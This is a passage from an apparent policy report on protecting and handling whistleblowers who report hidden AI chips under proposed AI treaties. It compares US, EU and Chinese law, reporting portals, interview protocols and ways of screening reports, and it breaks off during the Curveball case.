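The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is more generous to workers than the chip bill but vaguer about chips. It would give contractors and former staff the same protection as employees. Its ban on retaliation would cover blacklisting and punishment after someone had left, which might include a threat to a departing researcher's shares. No contract could waive these rights or force a worker into private arbitration first, and the chip bill has no equivalent clause.

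Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes Grassley's bill as covering workers at AI companies. The bill defines an employer more broadly, as any business engaged in commerce that pays workers, so it would also cover a haulage company's staff. Covered workers could report to a regulator, the police, Congress or a superior.

The report would have to concern one of the problems the bill lists, which include violations of federal law related to the development or use of AI and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Hiding a running cluster from a federal register would probably qualify. Hiding boxed chips is less certain to qualify, because the bill defines AI as systems that perform tasks, and a chip in a warehouse performs none. But a worker would need only a reasonable belief that the conduct was a violation,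 so one who was honestly mistaken on this point might still be protected.

Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups had written to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee handles the bill, to support it. Like the chip bill, it will lapse unless the current Congress passes it.

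### What a right to sue is worth

Under Grassley's bill, a worker would first complain to the Labor Department, which would notify the employer. The worker could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a law on corporate fraud, uses the same procedure. Richard Moberly, a law professor, reviewed decisions from its first three years and found that, excluding settlements, employees won only 3.6% of cases at the department's first stage and 6.5% of those that went on to a judge.

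Suppose an engineer loses her job and a year's salary of $150,000. Double back pay would bring her $300,000, so ignoring interest and other costs, she would break even on average with a 50% chance of winning. With a 3.6% chance, her expected award would be about $10,800, or 7% of the salary she lost.

Protecting people who report is difficult in large part because it is hard to prove the employer's motive. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that everyone still inside the company would notice. If a clerk reported a hidden chip stockpile, the owner could likewise dismiss the clerk and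 cite poor timekeeping.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers AI whistleblowers but would protect very few people who handle hidden chips. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed 2,000 missing chips would not qualify. Those employees must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could seriously harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

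The state's older labour law would help the accountant more. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects any employee who tells a public agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of state or federal law. A warehouse worker in Los Angeles who told BIS about mislabelled B200s could rely on it. The law also bars employers from punishing someone because a relative made a report. Other states offer much less. In Texas, which has many data centres, the state Supreme Court declined in 1998 to create a general protection for private employees who report illegal acts.

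Congress might also change California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors was reworking it to override only weaker state laws. It is unclear how either version would affect SB 53's whistleblower clauses.

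The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers the widest range of people. It protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including the self-employed, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. A forklift driver whose employer delivers to a data centre would qualify. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered a loss, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. In American cases the burden of proof is on the worker, which makes them hard to win.

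Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, which ten thousand H100s could reach in about 12 days. The directive would protect an employee who reported a developer for failing to give this notice. A report about boxed chips would not reveal a breach, because the Act does not require anyone to declare chips. If the EU set up a chip register, it would need to add the law creating it to the list of laws that the directive covers. The directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place, which limits its use against a government.

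### Protection from one's own government

Article X of the MIRI draft treaty would protect people who report on governments as well as firms. They could report matters including concealed chips, undeclared data centres and false declarations. Public officials, contractors and suppliers would have the same protection as employees, as would family members and close associates who help the informant or are at risk because of the report.

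Parties to the treaty may not punish any of these people, whether through dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment, cancelled visas or limits on travel. Confidentiality agreements that restrict a protected report are void. Governments must offer asylum or humanitarian protection to informants and their families, issue safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their transit. A government that mistreats an informant, or reveals a protected identity without authority, breaches the treaty.

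Scher and colleagues added these terms because nuclear inspections lack them. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's inspection agreements protect informants from retaliation by their own governments.

Their draft protects only people who give credible information in good faith. The EU directive requires only that the person had reasonable grounds to believe the information, whatever their motive. The directive's rule is safer for a treaty, because a hostile government could accuse any informant who hoped for money or asylum of acting in bad faith.

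Article X also contains a conflict that could expose informants. The treaty's technical body must protect their identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. But it must also give the United States and China all information relevant to compliance, without filtering or withholding any. If a technician reported a hidden Chinese site, Chinese officials would apparently be entitled to the report. Even without the technician's name, a description of one warehouse on one night shift might leave only five or six suspects. The draft needs an exception for reports about the state that would receive them.

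### Secrecy law in the United States and China

The ban on prosecution would conflict with the criminal law of both leading parties. Under the US Espionage Act, anyone who passes national-defence information to a foreign government or one of its citizens can face life in prison or, in narrow circumstances, execution. Prosecutors must show that the person intended the information to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would. The law could therefore apply to an American official who told a foreign inspector about a secret government cluster.

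The US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 would do little to protect people who report hidden chips to foreign inspectors. It covers most federal civil servants, but it protects disclosures of classified information only to approved American officials, such as an inspector general. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate took up a bill to protect contractors' staff from reprisals ordered by federal employees. That bill would extend domestic protection, but it would not make it lawful to give classified information to a foreign inspector.

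China's Criminal Law punishes people who unlawfully supply state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation or individual, usually with five to ten years in prison. The most serious cases can carry a life sentence or the death penalty. The Supreme People's Court interprets "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that concern national security or interests, so a warehouse's address could count even if nobody had classified it.

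In 2016 Chinese state television reported that Huang Yu, a computer technician, had been sentenced to death for selling some 150,000 classified documents to a foreign power. His wife and brother-in-law, who also worked with secrets, received prison sentences. Selling documents over several years is very different from reporting a treaty violation, but unless the law changed, a technician thinking of reporting a secret site would have little reason to expect the courts to make that distinction.

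Each government could write an exception into its secrecy law for people who report treaty violations, as Rotblat proposed for nuclear weapons. In the United States this would probably take an act of Congress, because courts do not usually let a treaty alone override a criminal statute. Other parties could check the wording of the exception before the treaty took effect and watch for public notices of the exception, as Bohn suggested. A government could still break its own law after changing it.

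### Who would enforce the treaty inside a closed state

Courts in a closed state would probably not enforce Article X against the security service, so enforcement would fall to the other parties. Under the draft, a state that suspects a breach notifies the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, but it cannot free a prisoner. The Council's first two members would be the United States and China, so either could end up judging its own conduct.

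Other states would also have to learn of the arrest. Chinese law allows the police to hold national-security suspects at a designated place outside the ordinary detention system for up to six months, and their families may not learn where. A government could prosecute the informant for corruption or theft and deny any link to the report.

A protest could do harm, because to claim that a prisoner is a protected informant, the verifier must confirm that he was its source, which may be what his interrogators want to know. If the verifier stays silent, it gives up the treaty's protection for him. A government unsure who talked could arrest several people and see which arrest the verifier protests.

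The treaty could ease this problem by borrowing the EU's reversed burden of proof. If the state detained or dismissed anyone connected with a suspected site within, say, a year of an inspection request, it would have to show that the reason was unrelated and let inspectors meet the person in private. The verifier could then ask about everyone on the staff list without saying whether any of them had reported. This would work for declared sites, where inspectors know the staff, but much less well for a secret warehouse whose workers aren't on any list.

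### Asylum and the journey out

Asylum can protect informants who are able to leave their country, without requiring any enforcement inside it. Scher and colleagues suggest the 1951 Refugee Convention as a framework but concede that it may need to be amended or supplemented. The Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as political opinion, but the informant's home state may claim that it is prosecuting an ordinary crime.

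Some informants could argue that exposing their government was a political act. In 2000 a US appeals court held that whistleblowing against officials can count as political opinion, in the case of Grava, a Filipino customs officer who had exposed corrupt superiors. This argument would be stronger for an engineer who acted out of fear of AI than for a driver who acted for a reward. A clause making treaty reports a ground for asylum in themselves would give both the same basis for a claim.

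The other precedents that Scher and colleagues cite come from the Cold War and its aftermath. The CIA Act of 1949 lets the United States admit up to 100 defectors and immediate family members a year when this serves national security or intelligence work. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology. Both laws let the receiving country choose whom to admit. Article X would oblige governments to take in even people who are of no further use to them after they report. This would protect a warehouse worker better, but governments would find it harder to accept.

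Edward Snowden's case shows what a safe-conduct document would need to do. In June 2013 the United States charged him under the Espionage Act and revoked his passport, and he spent more than a month in the transit area of a Moscow airport. Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua offered him asylum, but he had no safe route to any of them, and Russia took him in. Article X would give someone in his position valid papers and require governments to coordinate that person's travel. It could not make border guards let an informant out of their own country, so an informant still at home would need a believable reason to travel or help from a foreign intelligence service.

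### The reward for reporting the informant

Anyone who reports a Chinese stockpile would have to hide from people who could claim a reward for reporting them. In June 2022 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, set national rewards for reports of acts that endanger national security. They range from a certificate or a sum below 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The city of Beijing had offered up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) since 2017. The ministry accepts anonymous reports, and Chinese law requires citizens to report spying they discover. Under a similar scheme in the United States, the attorney general can pay up to $500,000 for information that helps to catch a spy.

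The ministry's top reward tier starts at a small fraction of the $3.1 million that a minimum award of 10% would bring for 1,000 H100s. But the two rewards are offered to different people. A colleague who sees an engineer photographing serial numbers can claim the ministry's money without risking anything, and the engineer's much larger reward gives the colleague no reason to stay quiet unless the engineer shares it.

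The formula for the chance of at least one report also applies to the risk that someone reports the informant. Suppose three people notice the informant acting oddly and each has a 10% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 27%. If a cash reward doubles each person's chance, the combined chance rises to 49%, and the informant's expected loss from arrest nearly doubles.

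An informant can reduce this risk by telling nobody, but relatives who might need to leave the country have to know something. The more people the asylum offer covers, the more may know about the plan before it is safe. A verifier could bring the family out first under an ordinary pretext, such as study or medical treatment, although a sudden departure might alert the security service.

Chinese counter-espionage law also lets the authorities reduce or waive punishment for people who confess. Someone who contacts a foreign verifier and then loses courage may get leniency by confessing and handing over the address, password or name that the verifier supplied. If the verifier gives every informant the same contact details, one such confession could expose the other informants.

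## Channels for reports from employees and the public

A report about hidden AI chips can fail at several points between the person who noticed them and an authority that can act. The person may not know where to write, the authority may take reports only from certain people, a security service may read the message first, or investigators may have no way to ask follow-up questions. A good website deals with most of these problems where people can contact a regulator freely, but a technician whose employer monitors his phone and computer needs another channel.

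### Online portals

The SEC's tip form shows that an authority can take tips while requiring little information. According to *Tips, Complaints and Referrals Intake and Resolution (TCR) 3.0* (2020), the SEC's privacy assessment of the system, a tipster must name at least one person, organisation, website or social media account, describe the alleged wrongdoing, and state whether the tip falls under the whistleblower programme. Nearly everything else is optional, including supporting documents. The SEC estimates in *Welcome to Tips, Complaints, and Referrals* (2024) that the form takes about 30 minutes. The tipster then receives a submission number to quote when sending more information.

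A chip regulator's form would need different questions from the SEC's, which starts from a named wrongdoer. A warehouse worker may know where the chips are but not who owns them, especially if a shell company pays the rent. An address, a chip model, the number of boxes and a photograph of one serial number would help an inspector more than a company name.

Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip, but anonymous tipsters need a lawyer to qualify for a reward. If a tipster leaves no name, lawyer or contact details, the SEC cannot reply and can only hope that the person returns with more information. The National Law Review cites the SEC's 2016 report, in which almost a quarter of award recipients had reported anonymously through a lawyer.

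Most SEC divisions and offices have staff who can search the agency's records of tips, although the agency can restrict access to sensitive notes and documents. Such broad access may be acceptable for securities fraud, but an authority that took reports about a foreign government's chips would need to give access to far fewer people, because one spy on its staff could search the database for reports about his own country.

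The portal in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would accept reports about goods that smugglers are about to export, as well as those already abroad, so BIS might be able to stop a shipment before it left. The text the US Senate passed lets people report anonymously "as an alternative to" using the portal, but it does not describe that alternative or clearly require the portal itself to accept anonymous reports. If a person left no means of contact, BIS also could not send them the regular updates that the bill requires. A lawyer could pass on the updates without identifying the client, but a forklift driver in Malaysia, for example, is unlikely to have a lawyer.

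In late November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a reporting tool at its AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies are among the people who can use it. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions anonymously. Such inboxes usually require a case number and a password, so the informant has to log in again to see whether investigators have replied.

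The tool is open only to people with a professional connection to certain AI providers, so a driver for an independent haulage firm might not qualify. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the breaches the tool covers, which include banned uses of AI and violations of the duties on general-purpose models, but not undeclared chips. Anyone else can complain through the European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it requires a name and contact details, so a resident who noticed an unlisted data centre next door could not complain anonymously.

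| | SEC form | BIS portal in the Senate bill | EU whistleblower tool | EU complaints tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Almost anyone, of any nationality | People who work with or for certain AI providers | Any person or organisation |
| What they must give | A subject, a description and their whistleblower status | Left to BIS, but an award requires a statement under penalty of perjury | An account of the suspected breach | Country, detailed description, name and contact details |
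| Anonymous reports | Yes, but a reward requires a lawyer | Yes, by an undefined alternative route | Yes | No |
| Questions to an anonymous reporter | Through the lawyer | Through a lawyer, if there is one | Through the secure inbox | Not applicable |

A portal for reporting hidden chips could combine the SEC's open access with the EU's inbox. It would also need to be available in the languages spoken where smugglers work, including Chinese, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese.

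### Employees under surveillance

Internet tools protect a message while it travels. TLS, the encryption built into web browsers, hides what a person sends to a website. A virtual private network hides from the local network which site the person is visiting, and Tor passes traffic through several relays so that observers cannot easily link the sender to the recipient. Baker and colleagues point out, in their working paper's appendix on whistleblower programmes, that none of these tools was designed for somebody under video surveillance or using a computer with a secret back door. A camera can film the screen, and a tampered computer can record every keystroke before the encryption starts. The employer might also block or change the message.

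China's internet filters already block Tor and many foreign websites. The verifier could send test messages from different cities to check whether a portal was reachable, much as Melman's inspectors would have posted test letters. These tests would reveal blocking but not physical surveillance, such as a camera behind someone's desk.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest meeting in person, at an office near the workplace in a building that the verifier guards. An employee who went there on her own initiative would give herself away, so their protocol requires the inspected party to send many of its relevant staff regularly for short visits. The employer sees everyone go in but cannot tell who reported something. All visits last the same time, because a longer one would attract attention.

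The office also reduces the risk that one frightened informant will expose the others by confessing, because the informant has no secret address or password to reveal and the whole staff has visited the building.

One interview room, open six hours a day, could serve a site with 500 employees. If each came four times a year for half an hour, the visits would take 1,000 hours. A company with 100,000 employees would need about 130 rooms. Two companies of roughly that size are Amazon's cloud-computing business and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. For such companies, Baker and colleagues would limit visits mainly to the most relevant staff, which would miss some people who know something. Employees who aren't closely watched could still use Tor or a similar service.

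The verifier could also expose an informant by acting too quickly. If 500 employees made 2,000 visits a year to a hidden warehouse, about eight would come each working day. If inspectors arrived two days after a report, the owner would have about 16 suspects. Waiting until everyone had visited again would make all 500 suspects, but it could take three months, by which time a hidden cluster could have finished a banned training run. The verifier could instead inspect often and at random times, so that an inspection prompted by a report did not stand out.

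### Who comes to the office

The employer draws up the list of staff, so it could leave out the people who know about the chips or send impostors. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier look for publications and social media profiles, test whether a person knows what someone in that job should know, and compare the number of employees with what is normal for the work. People on the list could also reveal that it was incomplete or included impostors.

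These checks suit engineers better than warehouse staff. A chip designer usually has a degree, a career history and colleagues who know her by name, while a night watchman may have no public record, and an impostor could learn his job in an afternoon. Impostors are also unlikely to reveal the deception if the employer chose them for their loyalty. Staffing ratios would help at a large data centre, where the verifier could estimate how many technicians each hall needs, but a warehouse might need so few people that one missing name would not look suspicious.

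If treaty members put monitoring features in AI chips, a state that wanted to disable those features would probably need hardware security researchers, who are few enough that a verifier could contact nearly all of them. A specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200, including graduate students, and thought that only a handful of groups there were very good at attacking hardware. Another put the number of serious researchers in Europe at 200 or more. The verifier could give most of the leading researchers a chance to report an approach from a government. This would help against tampering with chips in use but not against stockpiling, because storing chips in boxes takes no such expertise.

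### Comparing declarations with what employees know

Few employees know what is on the register, so Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier compare what each employee knows with what the employer has declared. The employee can read the part of the declaration that concerns her work, or describe facts that should match it.

For example, a company might declare 8,000 chips in 1,000 servers but keep 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers. Five technicians each look after one hall of 250 servers, and none of them knows the total. If each one tells the verifier how many servers are in their hall, the verifier can add up the answers and find 250 more than the company declared, without any technician having to suspect anything or accuse anyone.

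The company could defeat this by putting the extra 250 servers in one hall and staffing it with people who will lie. The other four technicians would then truthfully report 1,000 servers, matching the register. But the company would have to keep its undeclared chips separate and find loyal staff who could run them, and the people who built the hall, supplied its power or delivered the servers might still mention it. Baker and colleagues accept that, with enough secrecy and loyalty, every accomplice could lie.

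The order of the questions matters too. An employee who reads the declaration first can spot an error that the verifier would not have thought to ask about, but a coached employee only has to agree with it. If the verifier asks for the facts first, coached employees all have to remember the same false number.

Some declarations would contain secrets that the employer does not want the verifier to see, such as training code or the amount of computing time given to each project. For these, Baker and colleagues describe a simple arrangement using one personal computer:

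1. The employer loads the declarations onto the computer, and its representative stays in the room to prevent anyone from copying them.
2. The employee reads the parts that concern her work. Representatives of the employer and the verifier are both present, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
3. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. By comparing it with the hash of the declarations submitted elsewhere, the verifier can check that the employee saw the same version.

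The employee could then privately tell the verifier about any discrepancy. This procedure would rarely be necessary for a chip register, because the verifier would already have the list of locations and quantities and could show the employee the relevant lines.

A brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists who advise the UN secretary-general, includes whistleblower protection among four ways of verifying AI development, because protected employees could credibly confirm what their employers claim. This would help an honest owner, since consistent accounts from hundreds of employees are some evidence that the register is right, though weak evidence if the government has told everyone what to say.

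### Limits on what employees may say

A state would not send its engineers to a rival's office if they could hand over its AI models there. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance on what an employee may disclose. Employees could describe the violation in general terms and give enough information to investigate it, but they could not hand over digital copies of models, data or code unless the verifier used technology that kept the contents confidential.

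The two sides could also agree on which questions the verifier may ask. The employer could then learn from its staff whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. However, this would give the employer a reason to question people after their visits, and a security service could use the same conversations to look for informants. Giving every visitor the same fixed list of written questions would reduce the need for questioning afterwards.

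Baker and colleagues also suggest ways to make employees more willing to report violations. Companies could train staff in the rules, test their knowledge and consider attitudes to compliance when hiring. Industry and political leaders could publicly describe whistleblowing as legitimate. Rewards and asylum could also encourage reports, with rewards given only if the verifier had independently confirmed the allegations. Training is probably the most useful of these measures for detecting hidden chips, but it depends on the employer, who could teach the rules badly or hire people who do not care about them.

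The whole protocol relies on the inspected party's cooperation, but other states could treat a refusal to send staff as a warning and act on it. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The verifier would never invite twenty people guarding boxes at an undeclared address, but it might learn of them from someone at a declared site, such as a purchasing clerk who ordered more chips than arrived, or a technician who helped pack up servers and never saw them again.

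### Smartphones and the revival of citizen reporting

Members of the public might also notice evidence of a hidden stockpile. In the early 2010s, smartphones and social media led American officials and researchers to revisit Rotblat's idea of societal verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, studied it as part of a wider verification project. Hartigan's *Leveraging New Tools for Verification in the Facebook Era* summarises a paper that she and her colleague Corey Hinderstein presented in July 2012. They thought satellite images, trade data, Facebook posts and tweets might help show what a state was doing with its nuclear arsenal and whether it was hiding anything. They proposed using these sources to supplement other verification methods.

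Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, had suggested something bolder a month earlier in a lecture named after Rotblat. In *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Gottemoeller, 2012), she imagined a "public verification challenge", in which a government would ask its own citizens to help prove that it was obeying a treaty. Under some form of international supervision, people with smartphones would check, for instance, that the state had no extra missiles in the woods. She also described an app that would detect tremors with the motion sensors in tablets. If many tablets shook at almost the same time, analysts could locate the source and investigate whether it was an earthquake or a secret nuclear test.

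Her main evidence that crowds can find things was a 2009 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The agency moored ten red weather balloons in visible places across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. More than 4,300 teams took part, involving an estimated two million people from 25 countries. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in 8 hours and 52 minutes, largely without looking for balloons itself. It promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited that person, $500 to the recruiter's recruiter, and so on. This gave even people who had no chance of seeing a balloon a reason to recruit others.

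A chip authority could borrow this payment scheme. A driver's cousin abroad might never see the warehouse, but would have a reason to tell the driver about the reward. In a closed state this would be dangerous, since the payments would depend on a record of who had told whom. The contest was also much easier than a search for hidden chips, because the balloons were outdoors and brightly coloured, and everyone knew there were exactly ten.

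Gottemoeller acknowledged that a government might rig its own challenge and that citizens in some countries would not be free to take part. She also recognized that officials might gather information from people's devices without their knowledge or punish those who helped. She thought careful handling might conceal the sources even when the locations became public. She suspected that open information might become harder to obtain. Chinese data companies did restrict foreign access to certain corporate records in 2023, although C4ADS could still use procurement records to trace chips in 2026.

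In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* debate, Ibrahim and colleagues disagreed about where the public could help most. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, from Malaysia, argued that it could help most with supply chains. He expected journalists and existing monitoring systems to detect the use of a banned weapon, but few international rules covered the trade in parts, and reporters were unlikely to discover violations there. Ibrahim Said Ibrahim, from Egypt, cited the exposure of Natanz and proposed that the IAEA open a safe, anonymous channel for reports from industry professionals and the public. No international body has a mandate to receive such reports about AI chips.

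The supply-chain argument applies well to chips because people in the trade may handle them at every stage, whereas a passer-by can see only the outside of a building.

### What outsiders can see

The table shows what different outsiders might notice. The entries are inferences from how data centres and warehouses work.

| Outsider | What they could notice | Running data centre | Chips in boxes |
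|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Building work, new power lines, generators, fan noise | Often | Almost never |
| Satellite analyst | Substations, cooling equipment, heat | Often, if the site is large | No |
| Trade-data analyst | Importers, quantities, prices | Can show that chips arrived, but not where they run | Can show that chips arrived, but not where they are |
| Lorry driver | Collection and delivery addresses, number of pallets | During installation | Yes, but only as ordinary freight |
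| Repair shop | Faulty chips and their serial numbers | Yes | Rarely, since unused chips seldom need repair |
| Journalist | Documents, sources, the site itself | Yes | Only if a source leads there |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, social media posts, news reports and suppliers' records as supplements to their main verification layers, because a determined owner could avoid them, for instance by building a data centre underground.

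Data centres need transformers, cooling units and network cables, and the firms that sell this equipment keep invoices with information that satellite images don't show. A supplier who had equipped an unregistered building could report it without ever having seen a chip. Chips stored in boxes need none of this equipment, so these suppliers would have no sales to report.

A chip register could let anyone check a serial number. A repair shop or second-hand buyer would enter the number and learn only whether the chip was registered, not the owner's name or address. If people looked up the same number in two distant cities, that could also reveal an owner who had copied numbers from declared chips. Bloomberg identified the rack in Shanghai through a warranty database, which suggests that such look-ups could work, at least for chips that somebody has unpacked.

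### The TSMC-made chip in a Huawei product

Outsiders have uncovered one large violation of chip controls. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronic products apart, found that an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei appeared to have come from TSMC. US export controls barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Grunewald (2025) recounts in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that TechInsights told TSMC, which then reported the matter to US authorities. By then TSMC had shipped millions of chips, reportedly enough for Huawei to build more than a million Ascend 910C processors, which use two chips each.

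The laboratory could identify the chip's origin without an informant, because a chip's internal layout is physical evidence that its maker cannot easily remove. But it needed a chip to take apart. Huawei was using its processors commercially, so an outside laboratory could get one, which would not be true of chips locked in a government warehouse. The examination also did not reveal where the other chips were.

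An informant inside the supply chain could have come forward much earlier, if anyone there knew who the real customer was. Grunewald calculates that a reward programme like the one in the Senate's bill could have paid such a person more than $150 million, even if TSMC had made only half the chips by then. That is about 30% of half the $1 billion penalty that TSMC reportedly faced. No such programme existed, so we can't tell from this case whether the reward would have led anyone to come forward.

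### Press investigations

Journalists have found smuggled chips mostly by combining documents with interviews. Grunewald cites three cases reported in 2024, which together involved nearly 10,000 H100s worth about $230 million. The evidence included interviews with smugglers, procurement records and warehouse visits. The smugglers seem to have talked to reporters without an official reward, perhaps because they were advertising to buyers or thought that nobody would prosecute them. They might have been less open with an investigator who had legal powers.

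Bloomberg used trade data to find a gap between Megaspeed's chip imports and its listed inventory. A chip regulator could likewise compare customs records with its register. This could show that chips were missing, but the regulator would need a visit or a witness to find them.

Lau and colleagues summarise reporting by *The New York Times* in late 2026 that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, and that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, less than four weeks after the newspaper published new allegations about Megaspeed and Nvidia, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

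Publicity may have sped up that decision, but the press reports came during a political scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, so their effect is hard to separate from that of pressure in Congress. Government agents had also already been investigating for at least a year. An employee whose report is stuck in a stalled inquiry might therefore do better with a journalist, though going to the press first could cost her a reward.

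Publication also warns the owner. If a newspaper prints a warehouse's address before inspectors arrive, the people who run it can move the chips elsewhere.

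## How reports are checked and acted on

Most reports of hidden AI chips would probably be wrong, because few buildings hold a hidden stockpile and many lawful ones look as if they could. Reports on secret weapons have had the same problem. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, a former US intelligence official who helped question about 50 Iraqi emigrants in Germany before the 2003 invasion called most of what they said "garbage". A verifier therefore has to find the few true reports before it accuses anyone.

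### Screening a thousand reports

As an illustration, suppose a verifier receives 1,000 reports in a year, of which 20 are true. Its staff check whether each address exists, whether the story is consistent and whether the informant could have seen what they describe. If this screen passes 80% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones, 16 true reports and 49 false ones remain. About one in four of those 65 is true, and the screen has rejected four true reports.

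Inspecting all 65 sites would be expensive and would anger many innocent owners. Staff could first look for independent evidence that is ten times more likely to exist if a report is true than if it is false. Finding it changes the odds from 16:49 to 160:49, raising the chance that the report is true from 25% to about 77%.

If staff found such evidence for 80% of the true reports and 8% of the false ones, about 17 reports would remain, 13 of them true. The checks would have rejected seven of the original 20 true reports, so the verifier should keep rejected reports on file in case a later one names the same address. Reports from two strangers that name the same warehouse are strong evidence, unless both people heard the same rumour.

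The result also depends on how rare true reports are. If only two of the 1,000 reports were true, a report that passed both steps would have a 24% chance of being true.

### Evidence that could confirm a chip report

The table lists evidence that could serve as the second test. The entries are inferred from how owners buy, ship and run chips, because nobody has yet checked such reports for a treaty.

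| Evidence | How the verifier would use it | How it can mislead | Use against boxed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Look them up in the manufacturer's records and the register | An informant can copy them from a photograph or a declared chip | Strong, if the informant can read a label |
| Sales records | Find who bought the chips and whether the buyer declared them | Shell companies can break the trail | Good |
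| Power data | Compare electricity use with the building's stated purpose | Other heavy users look similar, and an owner can generate its own power | None |
| Photographs | Check labels, surroundings and the time of day | Someone can stage, edit or generate them | Some, though a box may not hold what its label states |
| Site layout | Compare the doors, roads and loading bays described with satellite images | Anyone who has visited knows the layout | Shows only that the informant knows the site |

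Serial numbers are useful only if the verifier has a complete list to compare them with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspecting chip factories, auditing their inventories and interviewing their employees, which would help build that list. For chips made before the inspections began, the verifier would still depend on the manufacturers' old records.

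A treaty can also make reports easier to check by limiting where chips may be. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a rule that would confine data-centre chips to factories, data centres, and sites that store or destroy them, except during short periods in transit. An informant would then only have to show that a chip was somewhere else. The MIRI draft requires states to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and to wait for approval. A driver's report of a delivery could be checked against the list of approved transfers, even if the driver knew nothing about the list.

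### Why people send false reports

Many false reports would be honest mistakes. A neighbour might mistake a refrigerated warehouse's cooling units for a data centre's, or a porter might mistake boxes of gaming graphics cards for AI chips. Punishing such people would achieve nothing, and their reports are usually easy to dismiss once somebody checks the address.

Other informants would invent a stockpile for money, although research on existing programmes has found little sign that rewards lower the average quality of reports. Malicious reports are harder to screen out because the informant may know the site well. A dismissed manager could describe a real warehouse accurately and lie only about what is in the boxes, and a competitor could do the same to get a rival raided.

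A state might also flood the channel with false reports, as Rotblat feared. If it added 9,000 false reports to the original 1,000, and the first screen again passed 5% of the false ones, a surviving report would have a 3% chance of being right instead of 25%. After the second test, the chance would still be only 24%. Staff could reduce the damage by grouping reports with similar wording and first reviewing reports that contain a checkable detail, such as a serial number.

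A planted defector is more dangerous than thousands of crude false reports, because one well-prepared liar can pass tests that those reports would fail. The state that planted the defector could send inspectors to an empty site to discredit the reporting channel, or learn from the inspectors' questions what they already know. A rival could also invent a stockpile as a pretext for getting inspectors into a military base.

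### Curveball

A single informant, code-named "Curveball", misled the US government about Iraq before the 2003 invasion, despite warnings that he was unreliable. His case, described in the official inquiry into the intelligence failure (WMD Commission, 2005), shows how each stage of checking can fail.

Curveball was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer. He arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum, according to the National Security Archive. He told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for weapons after the invasion, recorded his claim that Iraq had seven of these units and that three had begun production. His detailed story also explained why UN inspectors had found nothing.

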